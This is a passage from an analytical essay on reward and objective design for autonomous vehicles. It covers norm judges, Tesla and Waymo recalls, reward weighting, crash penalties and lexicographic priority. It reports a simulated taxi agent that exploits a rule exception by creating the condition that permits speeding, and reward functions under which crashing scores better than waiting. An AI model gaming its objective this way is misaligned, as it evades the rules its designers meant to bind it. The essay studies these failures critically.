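A designer could treat the line beside the van in the same way. A stationary vehicle ahead would create an exception, and an oncoming car or a blind bend would cancel it. When the exception applied, the infraction column for crossing would show 0 instead of 1, but the vehicle would still have to weigh the higher chance of a death against the delay.

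The judge sends its verdict to the agent separately from the reward. For each action, the agent learns to predict the total reward and the number of violations that will follow. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward among those with the fewest expected violations. In one example, a taxi could earn 100 points by stopping illegally for a customer, 80 by speeding to a parking space, 60 by driving there at the limit of 50 km/h and 40 by driving there at 30 km/h. It drives at 50 km/h because that earns the most points without a violation.

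Alcaraz advises against subtracting a penalty for violations from the reward. If the reward has no upper limit, the agent may collect enough of it to outweigh the penalty. The argument is weaker for ordinary driving, where the reward for a trip usually has a known maximum and a designer can set the penalty above it.

The basic version counts all violations equally, so speeding once weighs the same as driving on the pavement once. The thesis suggests ranking or weighting the norms if a designer wants to distinguish them. If two arguments attack each other and no order of preference between the parties resolves the dispute, the judge may be unable to decide whether the norm applies, and it then treats the norm as not in force. The opposite default would be safer on a public road, because the ordinary rule would still apply when an exception was unclear.

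The agent can also exploit exceptions. The thesis reports tests in a simulated town of 10 by 10 squares with three norms, including a ban on speeding. The ban had an exception for late customers, and the program counted any passenger on board in the evening as late. In one version, time carried no penalty until the taxi had picked someone up. The agent learned to wait until evening, pick up its passenger and drive fast. This was not a violation, because the agent had brought about the condition that lifted the ban.

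The thesis calls this *norm avoidance* and proposes ways to reduce it. On a real road, a vehicle that is allowed to cross the line when its lane is blocked could choose a blocked lane in order to pass a queue. Designers should therefore prefer exceptions whose conditions the vehicle can't bring about itself. A grid with three norms can reveal a loophole like this, but it can't show how well the method would handle a whole traffic code, or sensors that misread the facts an exception depends on.

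### Rule-breaking by vehicles on the road

A manufacturer can also add an exception that is not in the law. In October 2020, Tesla released a "rolling stop" function to some users of its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the function let the car pass through a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 miles per hour (about 9 km/h) without stopping completely. The car could do this only if the driver had enabled the function, the car was already below that speed, visibility was sufficient, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the system detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, the car stopped.

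These conditions are consistent with treating a stop sign as evidence of danger, since they remove the duty to stop when the danger appears to be absent. Relying on that appearance is a weakness, because the condition that no pedestrian is detected is also met when the cameras miss one. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function, but accepted that it might increase the risk of a collision. After two meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function by a software update. NHTSA also listed a higher crash risk as the consequence of the defect. The report includes the conditions, but not the objective that governed the rest of the car's behaviour.

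In February 2023 the company issued its next, larger recall for rule-breaking, covering 362,758 vehicles, because the system might go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely or disobey speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

NHTSA opened a broader investigation in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million Teslas. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most reports involve cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Some crossed double yellow lines while driving straight, much as the vehicle at the van might.

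The opening document does not discuss the system's objective, and the incidents it describes could result from several faults. Some complaints allege that the car displayed the wrong signal colour, which suggests a recognition error. In other cases the car apparently stopped at the red light and then drove on. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. As with the agent that scrapes vans, the behaviour alone is not enough to determine whether the objective is at fault.

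Full Self-Driving requires an attentive driver, who remains responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA is therefore asking mainly whether the system's manoeuvres leave the driver enough time to intervene. In December 2025 the agency sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, about how well the system detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations* reports at least 80 violations by then.

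When Tesla searched its records for relevant cases by keyword, many of the results had nothing to do with traffic violations. In January 2026 the company still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to a document that NHTSA (2026) published. The agency extended the deadline to 23 February. Neither the number of records nor the number of complaints gives a rate of violations per mile.

NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations is separate from its investigation of doubts about how the system handles reduced visibility. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) lists the two separately. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the visibility investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome for the traffic violations investigation by mid-October 2026.

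A Tesla ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man, and the company's data confirmed that the car's driver assistance was on (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). This does not establish whether the system recognised the sign. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles. Its evidence includes three videos from social media and no reports of crashes, and NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate (UA.News, *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition*).

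Tesla has promised that its cars will exceed speed limits by no more than 10 per cent, according to *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish press report from Dagens PS. This ceiling would allow some speeding, but we can't tell from it how the system weighs speed against progress below the ceiling, or whether it penalises speeding at all.

In September 2025 a driverless Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about twenty cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing its buses, and in December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct the software.

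The duty to stop for a school bus protects people who are out of sight, such as a child who may step out from behind the bus. A planner that counts only visible pedestrians could treat the road as clear. But there is no public evidence that Waymo's software made this error. The company said that its vehicle in Atlanta had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible, which would make this a recognition failure. Outsiders cannot tell from a recall notice that describes a software correction whether engineers changed a detector, a hand-written rule or a penalty.

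### A reward that averages over rules

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes a camera image and text and outputs throttle and steering commands. The model was first trained to imitate an automated expert driver in the CARLA simulator, then refined by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Highway Code.

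The reward uses three rules, under which the vehicle should keep to a speed suited to the conditions, leave a safe distance to the vehicle ahead, and slow down for pedestrians and cyclists who have priority. A separate vision model identifies which rules are active in each image. For each image, the program samples four possible actions and projects where each would take the vehicle a moment later. An active rule scores +1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if not. The reward averages these scores, adds 0.05 times the fraction of active rules satisfied, and subtracts the squared difference between the action's throttle and steering and the expert's.

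If n rules are active and the action breaks v of them, the part of the reward that concerns rules is

R_rule = ((n − v) − v) / n + 0.05 × (n − v) / n = 1.05 − 2.05 × v / n

One breach therefore costs 2.05 / n, whichever rule the vehicle breaks.

| Active rules | Cost of one breach | Cost of two breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | – |
| 2 | 1.03 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.37 |

An average over the active rules sets no order of priority, because it gives every rule the same weight and lets success on one make up for failure on another. Failing to slow for a child on a crossing gets the same penalty as following a lorry slightly too closely. That penalty falls to a third when the speed and distance rules are also active, although the child is in no less danger. If the vehicle had to choose between failing to slow for the child and breaking both of the other rules, failing to slow would have the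 lower penalty, at 0.68 against 1.37.

The penalty is the same whatever the size of the breach, so exceeding the desired speed by 1 km/h scores −1, as does exceeding it by 50 km/h. The imitation term can also outweigh a rule. With three rules active, a throttle command that differs from the expert's by 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1, is penalized about as much as one breach.

These defects probably did little harm in the experiment, because slowing down usually helps satisfy all three rules. On about 3,600 test images, the best version satisfied the rules 97.6 per cent of the time, up from 92.9 per cent after imitation alone, and it was never recorded failing to slow for people with priority. A rule about solid lines would conflict with the others more often, as in the example of the van.

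The model that had learned only by imitation had a starting score of 92.9 per cent, but it failed to slow for people with priority in every test image where that rule was active. Its overall score was high because most of the checks were for speed, where it did well, and distance, where it did fairly well.

Dagda and colleagues also retrained the best version several times, each time removing one rule from the reward. They conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. The results for the distance rule fit this conclusion, since its violations rose from 5.9 to 8.0 per cent when it was removed. The results for the priority rule fit less well. Failures to slow for people rose from zero to 6.1 per cent without that rule, but also to 5.4 per cent without the speed rule and 4.4 per cent without the distance rule. Most of the improvement over imitation alone therefore did not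 depend on rewarding the priority rule directly.

The same checker supplied the reward and scored the test, so the results measure agreement with the checker more than safety. If the vision model fails to detect a pedestrian, the priority rule does not apply and the checker records no breach. The researchers also tested the model on recorded images rather than having it drive, so its errors could not build up over a journey.

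## Weighted sums and the exchange rates they imply

A reward that averages over traffic rules gives every rule the same weight. Designers who want to rank harms usually give each kind of harm its own weight and add up the results. For the van in the lane, the cost of an action would then be

C = w_death × P(death) + w_damage × P(damage) + w_infraction × N + w_delay × T

Here P(death) and P(damage) are the chances of a death and of property damage, N is the number of infractions, T is the delay in minutes, and the designer chooses the four weights w. The planner picks the action with the lowest C. This objective is *linear*, meaning that doubling any of the four quantities doubles the amount it adds to C.

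Only the ratios between weights affect the planner's behaviour. If the designer multiplies all four weights by ten, every penalty rises tenfold and the same action still has the lowest total. Each ratio is an exchange rate between two harms. With weights of 2,000 for damage and 100 for an infraction, one case of damage carries the same penalty as 20 infractions, so the planner would commit 19 infractions to avoid it. Four weights set six such rates, one for each pair of harms, even if the designer never calculates them.

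### Pricing the van

Suppose a death costs 10 million points, a case of damage 2,000, an infraction 100 and a minute of delay 0.5. One death then costs as much as 5,000 cases of damage, 100,000 infractions or 20 million minutes of delay, which is about 38 years. If the van will leave in five minutes, the costs are:

| Action | Death | Damage | Infraction | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
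| WAIT | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.80 |
| SQUEEZE | 0.15 | 40.00 | 0 | 0 | 40.15 |
| CROSS | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100 | 0 | 100.60 |

If the predicted wait is short, the car stays behind the van, because waiting has a much lower penalty than squeezing past. If the van will stay for 480 minutes, the penalty for waiting is 240.30, so the car squeezes past. It does so whenever the predicted wait is longer than about 80 minutes.

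Many people would find this odd, since the car risks someone's wing mirror to avoid driving over a line on a clear road. Apart from the infraction, the penalty for crossing is only 0.60 points, so the car crosses rather than squeezes past if the infraction penalty is below 39.55. Below that figure, each point of infraction penalty also adds two minutes to the longest wait the car will accept instead of crossing, so at 5 points it crosses if it expects to wait more than about 11 minutes.

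The penalty for a death has little effect here. Crossing adds 1 in 100 million to the chance of a death, which adds 0.1 points to the total penalty, the same as 12 seconds of delay. Doubling the penalty for a death would change none of these decisions. A designer who changed only this penalty would have to raise it above 40 billion points to make the car wait the full eight hours. But at the American rate of one death per 74 million miles, each kilometre of average driving would then add about 336 points, the same as 11 hours of delay, and the car would score better on most trips by not setting off.

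The penalty for a death matters more when the car chooses a speed. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h along 100 metres of parked cars adds 4.8 seconds to the trip and 0.04 points to the total penalty. It also cuts a struck pedestrian's chance of dying from 8.3 to 1.5 per cent, according to the German risk curve described earlier. If the chance of hitting someone were the same at both speeds, slowing would be worthwhile when that chance exceeded about 1 in 17 million. Doubling the penalty for a death halves that threshold, so the car would slow down on more streets.

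A linear objective also treats every unit of a harm as equally bad. The 480th minute behind the van adds the same penalty as the first, although a passenger may miss a flight in between. Knox and colleagues found a similar problem with measuring progress as the share of the route completed. A service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but passengers would much prefer the second.

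### Crashing halfway or staying parked

To find out what exchange rates researchers had chosen, Knox and colleagues examined ten of the 19 publications in their survey. Only one fully specified its task, so they wrote to the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details. They then compared the returns for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher return, though anyone would choose the parked car over a certain crash.

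Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* illustrates this with a small example. A car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 point when it crashes on the fifth. Its return is 3, while a parked car's is 0. Each reward looks sensible alone, but the progress rewards add up and the crash happens only once.

These are the returns for six of the nine, without discounting. The first four show the fault and the last two do not.

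| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, points per metre (CARLA, 2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, points for speed (CIRL, 2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The first reward function comes from the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so wrecking the car cancels a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The penalty for being entirely in the opposite lane is 2 points, 100,000 times the penalty for the wreck.

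CIRL, a system trained partly by imitation, reverses the usual ranking in another way. It deducts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 100 points for every step in which the car overlaps the opposite lane, with ten steps a second. Spending three seconds over the line to go round the van would lose the car 3,000 points, as much as hitting 30 pedestrians. The car also gains points at every step equal to its speed in km/h, so a fifth of a second at 60 km/h gains it 120 points, more than it loses for hitting a pedestrian.

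Despite these rates, the trained cars mostly would not crash on purpose, because a car that crashes also loses the points it could still have earned, as with EthicAR. In the CARLA example that loss is about 500 points, and it deters crashes far more than the damage penalty does. A car that can drive well still scores highest by arriving safely. The fault in the rates matters when the only alternative to a risky manoeuvre is to stand still.

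*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes such a case, in which an obstacle blocks the road and the agent drives into it because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision. The roundabout reward function would allow this at the van, because it subtracts 1 point per second and 10 points for a crash. If the van will not move before time runs out and the car cannot get round it, driving into it scores higher than waiting for more than ten seconds.

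One of the seven faulty reward functions was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to the safety standards of real roads. They had to assume a route length or a speed for several of the others. They chose assumptions favourable to good driving and expected other reasonable assumptions to give the same overall result, which seems likely given margins of hundreds of points.

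### The indifference probability

The two reward functions that rank a certain crash below staying parked could still be too lenient about a possible one. To test this, Knox and colleagues add the return for arriving safely and look for the crash risk at which driving and staying parked are equally good. If q is the chance that a drive ends in a crash, this happens when

(1 − q) × G_arrive + q × G_crash = G_parked

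and therefore

q = (G_arrive − G_parked) / (G_arrive − G_crash)

This value of q is the *indifference probability*. For the junction it is (0.8 + 1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.165. A policy that crashes on fewer than about one drive in six has a higher expected return than a parked car. For the seven reward functions that failed the first test, the formula gives a value above 1, so driving has the higher return even if every drive ends in a crash.

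A chance per drive is hard to judge without knowing how long the drives are, so Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance. For every crash there are (1 − q) / q successful drives of length L, plus the half drive that ended in the crash:

kilometres per crash = ((1 − q) / q + 0.5) × L

The junction route is about 20 metres long, and driving scores the same as staying parked at 5.06 successful drives per crash. If the car covers half the route before crashing, it travels 5.56 route lengths per crash, or about 110 metres. Under this objective, driving therefore scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 110 metres.

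The reward function for driving among pedestrians is the strictest of the nine. Its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, so it accounts for severity at least roughly. Its indifference probability is 3.8 per cent on a 40-metre route, or one crash per 1.02 km. (The paper's appendix prints the return for a crash as −515.71, but its other figures follow only from about −2,342.)

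Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the rate for all drivers of that age by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers would score higher by driving than by staying parked. The comparison is rough because the human figures count only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator may count any contact. But unreported bumps would have to outnumber reported crashes by about 2,000 to one to account for the difference.

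The indifference probability also depends on settings that look unrelated to safety. The junction task had a time limit of 20 seconds when the view was clear and 60 seconds when something blocked it. A parked car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second until time runs out, so its return is −1 with the shorter limit and −3 with the longer one. If a successful drive still takes four seconds, the longer limit raises the indifference probability from 17 to 35 per cent. At junctions where its view is blocked, the car can therefore run about twice the risk of a crash before staying parked scores better.

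A designer can also start from an acceptable crash rate and solve the formula for the penalty. Suppose a 10 km trip earns 10 points, a parked car gets 0, and the designer wants driving to score higher than staying parked only if the car crashes less than once per million kilometres. That is one crash per 100,000 trips, so the return for a trip that ends in a crash must be about −1 million. The calculation gives the designer a reason for the number, although it treats all crashes as equally severe.

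Some training methods undo such a choice by clipping rewards, which means replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1 million becomes a penalty of 1. Knox lists clipping among the pitfalls of reward design for this reason.

### A penalty so large that the car never moves

Researchers have a practical reason for keeping crash penalties low. A beginner crashes often, so if the penalty is large it soon learns that driving is worse than standing still. It then stops driving and collects no experience from which it could improve. With 10 points for arriving and 0 for staying parked, driving beats staying parked only if the penalty, meaning the size of the negative return for a crash, is below 10 × (1 − q) / q:

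| Crash rate | Largest penalty at which driving is still better |
|---|---|
| 1 drive in 2 | 10 |
| 1 drive in 100 | 990 |
| 1 drive in 100,000 | about 1 million |

A beginner that crashes on every second drive is right to stay parked under a crash penalty of 1 million, because it should not be on the road. Knox and colleagues accept that the agent can get stuck staying parked, but they reject making the objective more lenient for that reason. A penalty small enough to keep a beginner driving is far too small for a competent driver, and the definition of good driving should not depend on how well the agent currently drives.

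They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or using a small crash penalty at first and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. In the example, the penalty could start below 10 and reach 1 million once the agent crashes on fewer than one trip in 100,000. The agent then finishes training on the objective the designer wants.

This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it on a driving agent. They also did not show that agents can learn from a reward function that passes their tests, leaving that to later work. The penalty reaches its full value only once crashes are rare, which brings back the sampling problem from the first section.

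### Reward shaping

The temporary low penalty is a form of *reward shaping*, in which the designer adds rewards to help the agent learn, on top of those that measure what the designer wants. The bonuses and penalties for driving style in 13 of the 19 surveyed publications are shaping too, but in most cases they stayed until the end of training. Eight of those 13 were among the ten that Knox and colleagues examined closely. None of the eight said which rewards were shaping, or gave any assurance that the shaping left the best policy unchanged.

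A penalty meant as a training hint changes the exchange rates if it stays in the objective permanently. Suppose a designer adds a penalty of 1 point per second for being away from the centre of the lane, to teach the car to steer. Going round the van for five seconds now adds 5 more points than before. If the penalty for an infraction is 5 points, the car would wait almost 21 minutes before crossing instead of 11, although nobody decided that it should wait longer.

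Knox recommends considering potential-based shaping, a safe method. The designer gives every state a number, its potential, and rewards the agent for the change in potential at each step. Without discounting, the changes along a route add up to the last potential minus the first, whatever happened in between. A car that moves away from the centre of its lane loses points and regains them when it returns, so it receives guidance at every step but no lasting reason to prefer one route.

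The CARLA reward function penalises the *change* in how much of the car is in the opposite lane. A car that crosses the line to pass a van loses 2 points on the way out and gains 2 on the way back, so the infraction has no net penalty. This cancellation is useful if the term is only a hint to guide learning, but harmful if it is meant as a real penalty. A designer who wants the infraction to count has to penalise it once, without returning the points.

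### Tuning weights by trial and error

Until recently, few designers derived their weights from anything like an indifference probability. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the reward functions they reviewed simply added up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules without explicit weights, so the exchange rates depended on the units and sizes of the terms. Other researchers tuned weights by hand but, according to the review, had no intuitive guidelines for balancing one aim against another. Abouelazm and colleagues also warn that the best weights may differ between manoeuvres or contexts.

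Knox and colleagues contacted the researchers whose papers they had examined closely and asked how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that replied described adjusting the reward function until the agent drove well, as mentioned in the first section. The practice is common outside driving too. In a later survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, which Knox reports in his lecture, 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

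The designer stops adjusting the weights when the agent behaves well, but good behaviour shows only that the weights suit one learning algorithm, trained for a certain time on certain roads. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this with a simple grid game in which an agent has to find food and water. The reward functions that worked best with one learning algorithm or group of settings were often not the best with another.

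The researchers also watched experts design rewards for the game. According to Knox's lecture, 68 per cent overfitted their reward function to the setting they tested it in. One expert tried a reward function that scored about 138,000 points with a different algorithm, but chose one that scored about 1,000 with that same algorithm. When the researchers moved the food and water further apart, the best possible policies under 53 per cent of the experts' reward functions no longer did the task well.

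Most of the experts (83 per cent) had ranked the possible states from best to worst and assigned rewards in that order, without working out how the rewards would add up over time. The same mistake explains the car whose progress points outweigh its crash penalty. A designer who asks only whether a crash is worse than a second of good driving can answer correctly and still choose a penalty that half a minute of good driving would offset. The game is small and very different from traffic, but adding up rewards over time is, if anything, harder on a real road, where drives vary greatly in length.

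Hand-tuned weights may also fail when the agent improves. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changes abruptly and its performance on the true objective drops sharply. A designer who tuned the weights on a weaker agent would have had no warning. This is a reason to repeat a car's tests after every major improvement in training, even if the reward function has not changed.

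Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, trained agents to control a car's speed in a simulated town while a passenger asks for fast driving, comfortable driving or a stop. An agent loses 50 points for a collision and 10 each for running a red light, exceeding the speed limit and stopping without reason. The researchers chose these values "after empirical fine-tuning" and justify them as the best balance between safety and traffic efficiency, but do not report what the weights imply about acceptable crash rates.

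In fast mode, the car earns up to 3 points a second for its speed, so 17 seconds at the speed limit offset the penalty for a collision. In comfort mode, the maximum is 1.5 points a second, and offsetting a collision takes 33 seconds. A passenger who asks for a smoother ride therefore also doubles the weight of a collision relative to speed, which the researchers probably did not intend. In both modes, a needless stop carries the same penalty as running a red light, so an agent that is unsure whether a light is red has little reason to stop.

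Neither agent had a collision in 25 test drives. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because a car that crashed on one drive in ten would still complete 25 drives without a crash about 7 per cent of the time. The designers also used trial and error in a more defensible way, to teach the car to stop at red lights. They first penalised it for not braking within a set distance of a red light, but it either stopped too early or learned to avoid the penalty while still breaking the rule. They then placed an invisible stationary vehicle at the stop line, so that the car could treat the light like a queue of traffic. Knox and colleagues consider it reasonable to tune hints by watching the agent, as long as the designer keeps them separate from the true objective. But the designers tuned the collision penalty in the same way.

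### Prices in money

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money instead of tuning weights. The reward for a drive would be its effect on the expected net profit of everyone involved, including passengers, other road users and the operator. Because every term would have the same unit, the designer could add them without weights. Repairs and fuel already have prices, and for other outcomes the designer would estimate what people are willing to pay to obtain or avoid them.

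Governments have put a monetary value on the risk of death for decades. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) bases the *value of a statistical life* on what people are willing to pay to reduce their risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and would each pay $142 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. That is also the department's current figure for analyses with a 2025 base year, given in the March 2026 version of the guidance.

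The federal government also values time, at $21.80 an hour for local personal travel, according to a comparison of official figures by Caltrans (2026), California's transport department. Dividing the value of a statistical life by this figure gives about 650,000 hours, or 74 years, of one person's travel time. The extra 1 in 100 million chance of a death from crossing the line at the van is worth 14 cents, or 23 seconds of one passenger's time. The invented prices in the van example are of the same order of magnitude if a point is a dollar.

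The main advantage of this approach is that the exchange rates come from outside the training process. Nobody can quietly lower the value assigned to a death because the car hesitates at junctions, and critics can check and dispute the figure. The value also applies to small changes in risk, which are what a car deals with on an ordinary street. It was not meant as the price of killing a particular person, and it gives much weaker guidance when a child is already in front of the car.

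The figure is less objective than it looks. The US Department of Transportation started at $2.5 million in 1993 (*Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*, 2008). By 2011 it was using $6.2 million, and it attributed the rise since 2008 to changes in prices and incomes (US Department of Transportation, 2011). It then set $9.1 million for 2012, a 47 per cent increase that came with a full revision of the guidance (*Revised Departmental Guidance 2013*, 2013). Such a change makes no difference in the case of the van, but it would lower the threshold for slowing down past parked cars by about a third.

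Willingness to pay also depends on income. The department assumes that the value of a statistical life rises as people get richer, but applies one national figure to everyone at any given time. A company that estimated the value separately for each district would program its cars to take more risks near poorer pedestrians. Using one figure avoids this, but it is a decision about fairness that willingness-to-pay data cannot justify.

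Age raises the same difficulty. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission began valuing the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult figure, and it withdrew the policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. A car that used the higher value would slow down more near schools, which many people would welcome. But it would also weigh people by age, and German law forbids weighing people by personal characteristics when harm to human life is unavoidable.

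Traffic infractions remain hard to value even in money. Knox and colleagues note that the penalties for breaking the law include fines, lost time and possibly prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. This matters in the van example, where the value assigned to an infraction affects the car's choice far more than the value assigned to a death. The designer would still have to make up the most influential number, or replace it with an estimate of the danger that an infraction indicates.

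The most basic objection is that small benefits should not be added up and weighed against a death at all. Suppose the law allows the car to cross the line, so crossing incurs no infraction penalty. With the original weights, crossing then has a total penalty of 0.60 and waiting five minutes has a penalty of 2.80, so every car in the fleet crosses. Over 100 million such encounters, the fleet saves about 950 years of waiting, and on average one more person dies.

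Defenders can reply that human drivers and governments already make this trade. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* acknowledges that safety rules sometimes slow travel, and no country sets its speed limits low enough to prevent every death. A designer who refuses to state an exchange rate will still build a car that passes parked vehicles at some speed, and anyone can calculate an implied rate from that speed.

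This reply is convincing for delay, since a car that never trades any risk for progress cannot drive at all. It is less convincing for property damage. At $14.2 million per death and $2,000 per case of damage, 7,100 cases count as much as one death, and putting a higher value on a death only raises that number. Rule 7 of the German Ethics Commission, read literally, does not allow any amount of property damage to outweigh a life.

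## Strict priority and why one number cannot express it under risk

*Strict priority*, or *lexicographic order*, is the usual way to ensure that no amount of property damage outweighs a life. It ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "baby" because a comes before b, and the remaining letters make no difference.

### Life, then property, then infractions, then progress

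To compare two options, a planner lists the costs of each, starting with the most important aim, and looks for the first entry in which the lists differ. The option with the lower cost in that entry wins, whatever the later entries are. In symbols, a list u beats a list v if there is a position k such that

u_i = v_i for every i < k, and u_k < v_k

For the van in the lane, suppose the planner compares expected values in the order life, property, infractions, progress. Waiting has the lowest expected number of deaths, 5 in a billion below squeezing past, so the planner chooses it without comparing damage, infractions or delay. The car therefore waits for as long as the van stays in the lane.

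This assumes that a long wait is no more dangerous than a short one. If every five minutes of waiting carried a risk of 1 in 100 million, the car would squeeze past whenever the expected wait exceeded seven and a half minutes, because waiting would then be more dangerous. The time saved would still not affect the decision.

Two options almost never have exactly the same estimated risk, so lower-ranked aims rarely affect the choice. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) avoids this by setting an acceptable level of risk for each rule and treating all options below that level as tied. The next section discusses these thresholds and whether strict priority is the right aim.

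A single score for each outcome can express strict priority if outcomes are known in advance. If a drive always ends in exactly one of four ways, with a death, a damaged car, an infraction or a late arrival, then scores of −4, −3, −2 and −1 rank them correctly, as does any other set of scores in the same order. But when outcomes are uncertain and the planner averages their scores, the gaps between the scores matter as well as their order.

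### The axiom that strict priority breaks

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which choosing among gambles amounts to maximising the expected value of a single number, called utility. They described a gamble as a *lottery*, a set of outcomes with a probability for each, so every manoeuvre at the van is a lottery. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) restate these four conditions, or axioms, in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*.

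*Completeness* requires that, given any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or finds them equally good. *Transitivity* requires that if lottery p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. *Independence* requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. For example, a car that ranks waiting above crossing must also rank a coin toss between waiting and turning back above a coin toss between crossing and turning back. *Continuity* requires that, for any three lotteries ranked from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

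Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign each outcome a number such that the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Only the zero point and unit of these numbers are arbitrary.

Strict priority is complete and transitive. It also satisfies independence, because mixing in a third lottery adds the same amounts to both lists and shrinks every difference between them by the same factor, so the first entry that differed still differs in the same direction.

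Strict priority violates continuity. Suppose a car can either arrive late for certain or take a lottery in which it arrives on time with probability α and kills someone otherwise. At α = 1 the lottery is better, because the car is certain to arrive on time. At any lower value, even 0.999999999, the lottery is worse, because it carries some chance of a death and arriving late carries none. Continuity requires some value of α at which the two options are equally good, and no such value exists.

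A single number always creates such a point. Suppose arriving on time scores 10, arriving late 0 and a death −10 million. The two options are then equally good when the chance of a death is 10 / 10,000,010, or about one in a million. This is the indifference probability of the previous section, with a late arrival in place of the parked car. A larger penalty lowers this probability, but no finite penalty makes it zero, so an agent that maximises expected reward will accept some chance of killing someone to arrive on time.

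*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) likewise shows that in reinforcement learning, no single reward function is equivalent to strict priority over two reward functions, unless one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent or opposite. The paper also proves that if any single reward can replace several, a weighted sum of them can too, so a designer who has shown that no weights work doesn't need to try other formulas.

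### Ranked lists in place of single numbers

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped continuity and kept the other three axioms. As Shakerinava and colleagues state his theorem, preferences satisfy those three axioms if and only if one can assign each outcome a list of d numbers so that the chooser always prefers the lottery whose list of expected values is lexicographically higher. With d = 1, the list is an ordinary utility. So a designer who rejects continuity but accepts the other axioms can only use an objective that puts expected values in strict priority.

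A designer can change Hausner's lists in more ways than a single utility without changing any decision. Besides changing the unit and zero point of each entry, the designer can add any multiple of a higher-ranked entry to a lower-ranked one. For example, adding 500 times the chance of a death to the damage entry changes no decision, because the planner compares damage only when the chances of a death are equal. Adding damage to the death entry would break the priority. Strict priority therefore sets no exchange rate between property damage and a life, since every finite rate produces the same choices.

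Completeness is also open to doubt. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) report in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious", and show that a form of ranked list is still available without it. This result matters for rulebooks that leave some rules unranked against each other.

### The Safety First axiom

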